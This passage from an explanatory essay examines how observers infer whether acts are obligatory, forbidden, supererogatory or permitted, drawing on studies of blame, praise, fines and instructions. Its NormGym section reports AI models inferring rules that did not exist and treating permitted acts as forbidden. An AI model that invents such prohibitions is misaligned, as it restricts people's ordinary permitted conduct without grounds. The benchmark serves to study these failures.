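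### Typical responses

Each deontic category has a typical pattern of responses:

| Category | If someone does the act | If someone omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Usually no response | Blame, unless there is an excuse |
| Forbidden | Blame, unless there is an excuse | Usually no response |
| Supererogatory | Praise | No blame |
| Merely permitted | Neither praise nor blame | Neither praise nor blame |

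Suppose the neighbour on Ana's street adds reactions to the log of 100 car loans. Seven of the ten lenders whose cars came back late complained. The five who got dinner called it kind, and none of the other 95 complained about not getting dinner. Nobody commented on the route. These reactions suggest that returning the car late is forbidden, buying dinner is supererogatory and both routes are merely permitted, although the counts of each behaviour have not changed.

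Other evidence can help too, but each kind separates only some of the categories:

| Evidence | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Blame, excuses or apologies for omitting an act | Obligatory from the other three |
| Blame, excuses or apologies for doing an act | Forbidden from the other three |
| Praise for doing an act | Supererogatory from merely permitted |
| People do the act more when others are watching | Obligatory and supererogatory from merely permitted and forbidden |
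| People keep avoiding a tempting act when the reward for it rises | Forbidden from merely permitted |
| Explicit instruction | Any pair, if the wording is clear and the speaker has authority |

People praise both supererogatory acts and the performance of hard duties, such as McNamara's soldier staying on guard. To tell the two apart, an observer has to check whether anyone would blame the soldier for leaving.

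### Missing blame and misplaced blame

Blame provides no evidence about a rule that nobody breaks. Suppose 1% of readers in a library eat at their desks, and the librarian notices and scolds half of them. An observer who watches 100 readers has a 61% chance of seeing no scolding. The better people obey the rule, the longer she has to wait to see any. The 95 loans without dinner are more informative, because someone could have complained about each of them.

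People may stay silent even when someone breaks a rule. Staff may be afraid to criticise a manager, and a lender may forgive a late return or not notice it.

People also react badly to behaviour that is only odd. Someone who wears a cape to the office may get stares, jokes and fewer invitations to lunch, although no rule forbids capes. The children in the study by Roberts and colleagues disapproved of a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk. An observer who counts every frown as blame will therefore find too many prohibitions. She needs to apply Hart's test by finding out whether the colleagues would accept "you're wearing a cape" as a good reason for criticism.

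### Excuses and apologies

When Ana says she was late because the bridge was closed, she accepts that she was supposed to be back by noon. A borrower who came through the town centre does not need an excuse.

Excuses can reveal a duty even when nobody is blamed. If the closed bridge had delayed all ten late borrowers, perhaps none of the lenders would have complained, and returning the car by noon might have looked optional. But the borrowers would still have offered excuses, and the lenders would have judged whether those excuses were good enough, whereas nobody on the street judges excuses for not buying dinner.

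Apologies are less reliable. Many people say sorry when a stranger steps on their foot, or when they turn down an invitation they were free to refuse. How others react when someone does not apologise is a better test. A lender may be angrier with a late borrower who says nothing, while a host is unlikely to think that a guest who simply says "I can't make it" has done wrong. Even a sincere apology may be for breaking a duty that was outweighed, as when someone misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child.

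### Watching people and fining them

Suppose a tap sensor in an office toilet shows that 60% of people wash their hands when they are alone and 85% when a colleague is there. If washing were merely permitted, a colleague's presence should make little difference. The rise suggests that washing is either obligatory or supererogatory, but does not show which.

The u + n model shows why. The sum rises by 1.33, from 0.41 to 1.73. If being watched doubles norm pressure, the original n was 1.33, close to the illustrative value of 1 for supererogatory acts. If being watched raises norm pressure by only half, n was 2.66, close to the value of 3 for duties. To tell which, the observer would have to know how strongly people respond to being watched. Embarrassment also complicates the test, since many people who sing alone in a lift will stop when a stranger gets in, even though singing is allowed.

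Changing the incentives can help in a similar way. If shoppers still leave a charity's collection tin alone when it contains £100 instead of £1, a prohibition is a better explanation than lack of interest. But a new incentive can change how people understand the norm the observer is trying to measure.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, but their contracts did not specify what would happen if they were late. From the fifth week, six centres charged 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

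| Average late collections per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The share of late collections in the six centres rose from roughly 5% to 10% under the fine, so in the model u + n for arriving late rose by about 0.8. Since a fine makes lateness less attractive, the norm pressure against lateness must have weakened by more than 0.8. An observer who assumed that the norm pressure was unchanged would have to conclude that the fine made lateness more attractive to parents.

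Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and cannot choose between them. In the first, parents had feared an unspecified penalty for being late too often, and the small fine convinced them that nothing worse would happen. In the second, parents had seen the teacher who waited with their child as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Waiting was part of the teachers' job, so on this second explanation the parents had mistaken a duty for a favour.

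In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centres and again found that lateness rose under the fine and stayed high afterwards. But in later surveys, people who imagined being parents at a similar centre said a fine would make them less likely to be late.

Even if a fine discourages an act, that may not show that the act is prohibited, because prices also discourage people. A speeding fine and a motorway toll both cost a driver money, but the driver who pays the toll has done nothing wrong.

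### Praise also depends on how common an act is

Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, report six studies of what people praise and what they infer from praise. In the first, 150 Americans each named an act that they considered a duty and one that went beyond duty. They then rated both acts from 1 to 7. The averages were as follows:

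| | Duty | Beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| Praise deserved for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame deserved for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 |
| People should do it | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| The participant would do it | 6.52 | 5.11 |

These averages support the table of typical responses only as a matter of degree. A rating of 1 meant no blame, so participants thought people deserved some blame for omitting acts that went beyond duty. The ratings also varied widely. By a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations, omitting a randomly chosen duty would have a higher blame rating than omitting a randomly chosen act beyond duty only about seven times in ten.

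The more blame participants thought someone deserved for omitting an act, the more they thought people should do it, but their praise ratings had no reliable relationship with this judgement.

The later studies tested what people infer from praise. In one, 1,146 participants imagined visiting a foreign country whose customs they hardly knew. Either they or somebody else helped an elderly man with his bags, and a bystander then praised the help, mentioned it without praise or said nothing. When somebody else had helped and the bystander said nothing, participants estimated that 62% of people in the country would help. When the bystander praised the help instead, the estimate was 51%. Praise also made participants think that helping was less required and less expected.

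The effect was larger in a study of 580 people who imagined tipping a taxi driver 15% in an unfamiliar country and then overhearing a friend's wife discuss it. They rated how far people there felt required to tip, and how acceptable it would be to tip less than 15% next time, from 1 to 7:

| The friend's wife | Estimated share of people who tip at least 15% | Tipping is required | Tipping less is acceptable |
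|---|---|---|---|
| Praised the tip | 26% | 3.04 | 5.28 |
| Made no comment on it | 51% | 4.42 | 3.81 |
| Called it rude | 46% | 5.05 | 3.10 |

A study of 300 people who imagined tipping in a restaurant gave similar estimates after praise and after no comment, of 27% and 60%.

Participants therefore took praise as a sign both that an act was not required and that it was uncommon, which makes frequency a confounder again. If a resident praises a neighbour for declaring her babysitting cash to the tax office, declaring it might be supererogatory, or it might be a duty that hardly anyone fulfils. Conversely, a kindness such as holding doors for people whose hands are full may earn little praise because nearly everyone does it.

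An observer can reduce the problem by comparing acts that are about equally common, or by checking whether anyone blames people who omit the praised act. The studies cannot show how much each factor affects praise on its own. In the taxi study, for instance, participants' ratings of tipping as required correlated closely with their ratings of it as expected.

Blame can also be ambiguous. "Pretty rude" might mean that the tip was too small and a larger one is obligatory, or that tipping a driver at all is an insult and therefore forbidden. This ambiguity may be why estimates of how many people tip varied more after blame than after praise or no comment.

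Thanks have a similar weakness as evidence. Anderson and colleagues asked 99 people what they would say to praise someone for a good deed, and 37% included thanks. But people also thank others for doing their duty, so a lender's thanks for the returned car would not show that Ana was free to keep it.

### When an instruction is only advice

The simplest solution seems to be telling people the category. A lender can say, "You must be back by noon, you can take either road, and dinner would be lovely but you don't have to." In *Language matters*, Kuang and Bicchieri (2024) tested how people understand shorter messages. Participants got ten tokens and could share them with a charity. Most saw a message about donating all ten before deciding, and afterwards they explained what it had meant to them.

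Of those who read that donating everything was "permissible", 83% took this to mean the choice was theirs. About half of those who read "desirable" thought the message encouraged them to donate. "Should" was less clear. Of those who read it, 21% described it as a rule to follow, and 31% said they felt pushed and resisted.

The bare command to donate all ten tokens contained no word such as "must" or "should", but 61% of those who read it took it as a rule or part of the instructions. It also produced the highest rate of full donations, 35%, compared with 29% for "should". Participants were free to keep their tokens, so for many the command made an optional act look required.

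Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, discuss the same ambiguity in prohibitions. "Don't approach rattlesnakes" is advice, while "Don't hit your brother" is a rule. A newcomer who hears "Don't dax!" without knowing what daxing is cannot tell from the words alone whether daxing is forbidden or merely unwise.

Partington and colleagues used the Hibbles and Glerks again to find out what happens when people pass on such instructions. The first participants learned, for example, that purple berries were poisonous to Glerks and so unsafe for them to eat. Each then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child about the island. Participants in a second group each read one of these messages and wrote their own, and the process continued for four generations. The main study used five dangers, with about 90 people per generation for each.

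Nobody had told the first generation of any rule or punishment, but over the generations more of the messages gave only a command, such as "Don't eat the purple berries", without the reason. Participants also rated statements about the act from 1 to 6. The statement that the act was forbidden averaged 3.48 in a separate group who read the original text without writing a message, and 4.32 in the fourth generation. Average agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

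The first figure, 3.48, is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so some people were already inclined to treat a dangerous act as forbidden. A follow-up study helps to explain the change. It began with a weaker reason, that Glerks found the berries "icky". People given only a command rated eating the berries about 1.25 points more forbidden than people given a command with a reason. Asking "why not?" may therefore distinguish advice from a rule, but by the fourth generation many teachers could no longer answer.

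In another follow-up, the berries were initially described as unsafe for Hibbles. Glerk parents were supposed to teach their children this, but later generations increasingly thought that Glerks themselves must not eat the berries. A learner who trusts a bare command may therefore be wrong about whom it applies to, as well as about whether it is a rule. The participants were all English-speaking American adults. They could not ask their teachers questions, so misunderstandings may be less common in ordinary conversation.

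Even a clear instruction shows only what the speaker claims. A bank manager who tells staff they must give to a colleague's collection has not necessarily created a duty to give.

### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether AI models can learn unfamiliar norms from public sanctions. The model controls a newcomer who shares a café, represented as a grid, with several other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. All of the agents are subject to one of 50 norms, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. The norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot succeed by recalling ordinary manners.

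The newcomer isn't told the norm and is able to break it. Whenever any agent breaks the norm, a red X appears on that agent for one step. At least one background agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer has a chance to see sanctions even if it never breaks the norm itself. After 200 steps, the model keeps its final belief about the norm and starts new rounds in which taking the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation.

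| Results in the café | Joint success | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| People, best result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm it knew, so most of its difficulty lay in working out what the norm was. The human figure uses only the best result for each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but does not measure how well they do on average.

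The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation in this café brings an immediate sanction, a red X, so one of those moves should have been enough to refute the belief. The model revised it only after being sanctioned for one of its own moves.

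These results depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements of how closely stated beliefs, including its own, matched the real norms. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these judgements and disagreed with about 14%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying what others did. They took eight norms on which it had always succeeded and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned, such as waiting after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. According to the main text, it never identified the extra habit as the norm.

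The results in the appendix are less reassuring. Performance fell on the two norms that forbade leaving by a particular door. When the forbidden door was at the bottom, the model inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the other agents' pauses, and missed the rule about the door. It inferred a norm from a mere habit, even if it did not name "wait after every move" as the norm. Part of the fall could be due to chance, since the researchers had chosen norms on which the model had earlier scored perfectly.

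Models also inferred rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each final belief into separate rules and classed 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious. In one case, the model's final belief correctly described the shape of a queue but also required agents to leave by a certain route and keep out of certain areas. Public sanctions therefore did not prevent models from treating some permitted acts as forbidden.

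NormGym separates only permissible moves from impermissible ones. A move that doesn't receive a red X might be the only way to comply or one of many. The rule about the left door forbids the other exits but doesn't oblige anyone to leave, since a newcomer can avoid violations by never heading for its goals. Agents also never praise each other, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can distinguish supererogatory acts from obligatory ones.

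It also would not show that the model regards a violation as wrong. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each goal, so it has a reason to obey the norm even if it sees the penalty only as lost points.

### The objection that reactions are behaviour

A critic may object that scolding, thanking and apologising are also observable behaviour. If these reactions separate obligation, permission, prohibition and supererogation, then observed behaviour can distinguish them after all.

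The critic is right if "behaviour" includes reactions, but the five-step argument supports only a narrow claim about counts. A wide claim would be that even a complete record of what people do and say cannot settle an act's category. For ordinary social norms, this is usually false in practice. The neighbour's expanded log, for example, leaves little doubt that borrowers on Ana's street must return cars on time and need not buy dinner.

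The wide claim is more plausible if the record describes reactions only as movements and sounds. Suppose it shows that a lender raised his voice for ten seconds when the car came back at one o'clock. He was enforcing a norm only if he or others thought the lateness warranted the shouting, and he might just have been in a bad mood. The observer could check whether bystanders objected to the shouting, but their frowns and nods would raise the same question. Each reaction needs another to show whether people considered it warranted, which leads to a regress.

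The philosopher Robert Brandom tries to explain norms through how members of a group assess one another. *Implicit Norms* (Salis, 2019) explains that Brandom denies that a norm is just a regularity in behaviour, because any stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many rules. Seven complaints about late cars fit the rule "return the car by noon", but also "return the car by noon until next March, and by six after that". The same problem would arise if sanctions were just regularities in behaviour. The philosopher Trafford notes that Brandom therefore treats sanctions as normative themselves, so that there are "norms all the way down".

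Brandom gives the example of early humans without language who beat a member of their group with sticks for doing something incorrectly. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that such sanctions are only things the group is disposed to do, so if they determine what is correct, the account cannot distinguish what people tend to do from what they ought to do. Salis replies that the beating becomes a sanction only through the group's expectations of each other, which change what the member is entitled to do. Similarly, refusing to lend someone a car again could be a punishment if both people think the borrower has lost a claim to be trusted, or the lender might just need the car.

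This reply may rescue Brandom's account, but it does not help an observer who sees only movements, because entitlements are not visible. The regress therefore supports the wide claim as a point of logic, since no list of movements entails a norm.

An observer can still become fairly confident without such a proof. Suppose bystanders object to 60% of unwarranted scoldings but only 5% of warranted ones. If they let five separate scoldings pass, the evidence favours "warranted" by (0.95/0.40)^5, or about 76 to 1. An apology from the borrower would add to that evidence. But the 60% and 5% figures rely on knowledge of how people treat unfair criticism, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's learner needs assumptions that it cannot get from observation.

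Reactions are also better evidence about social norms than about morality. Even if nobody in a town criticises people who spend their savings on holidays, Hale could reply that everyone in the town is failing in their duty without knowing it.
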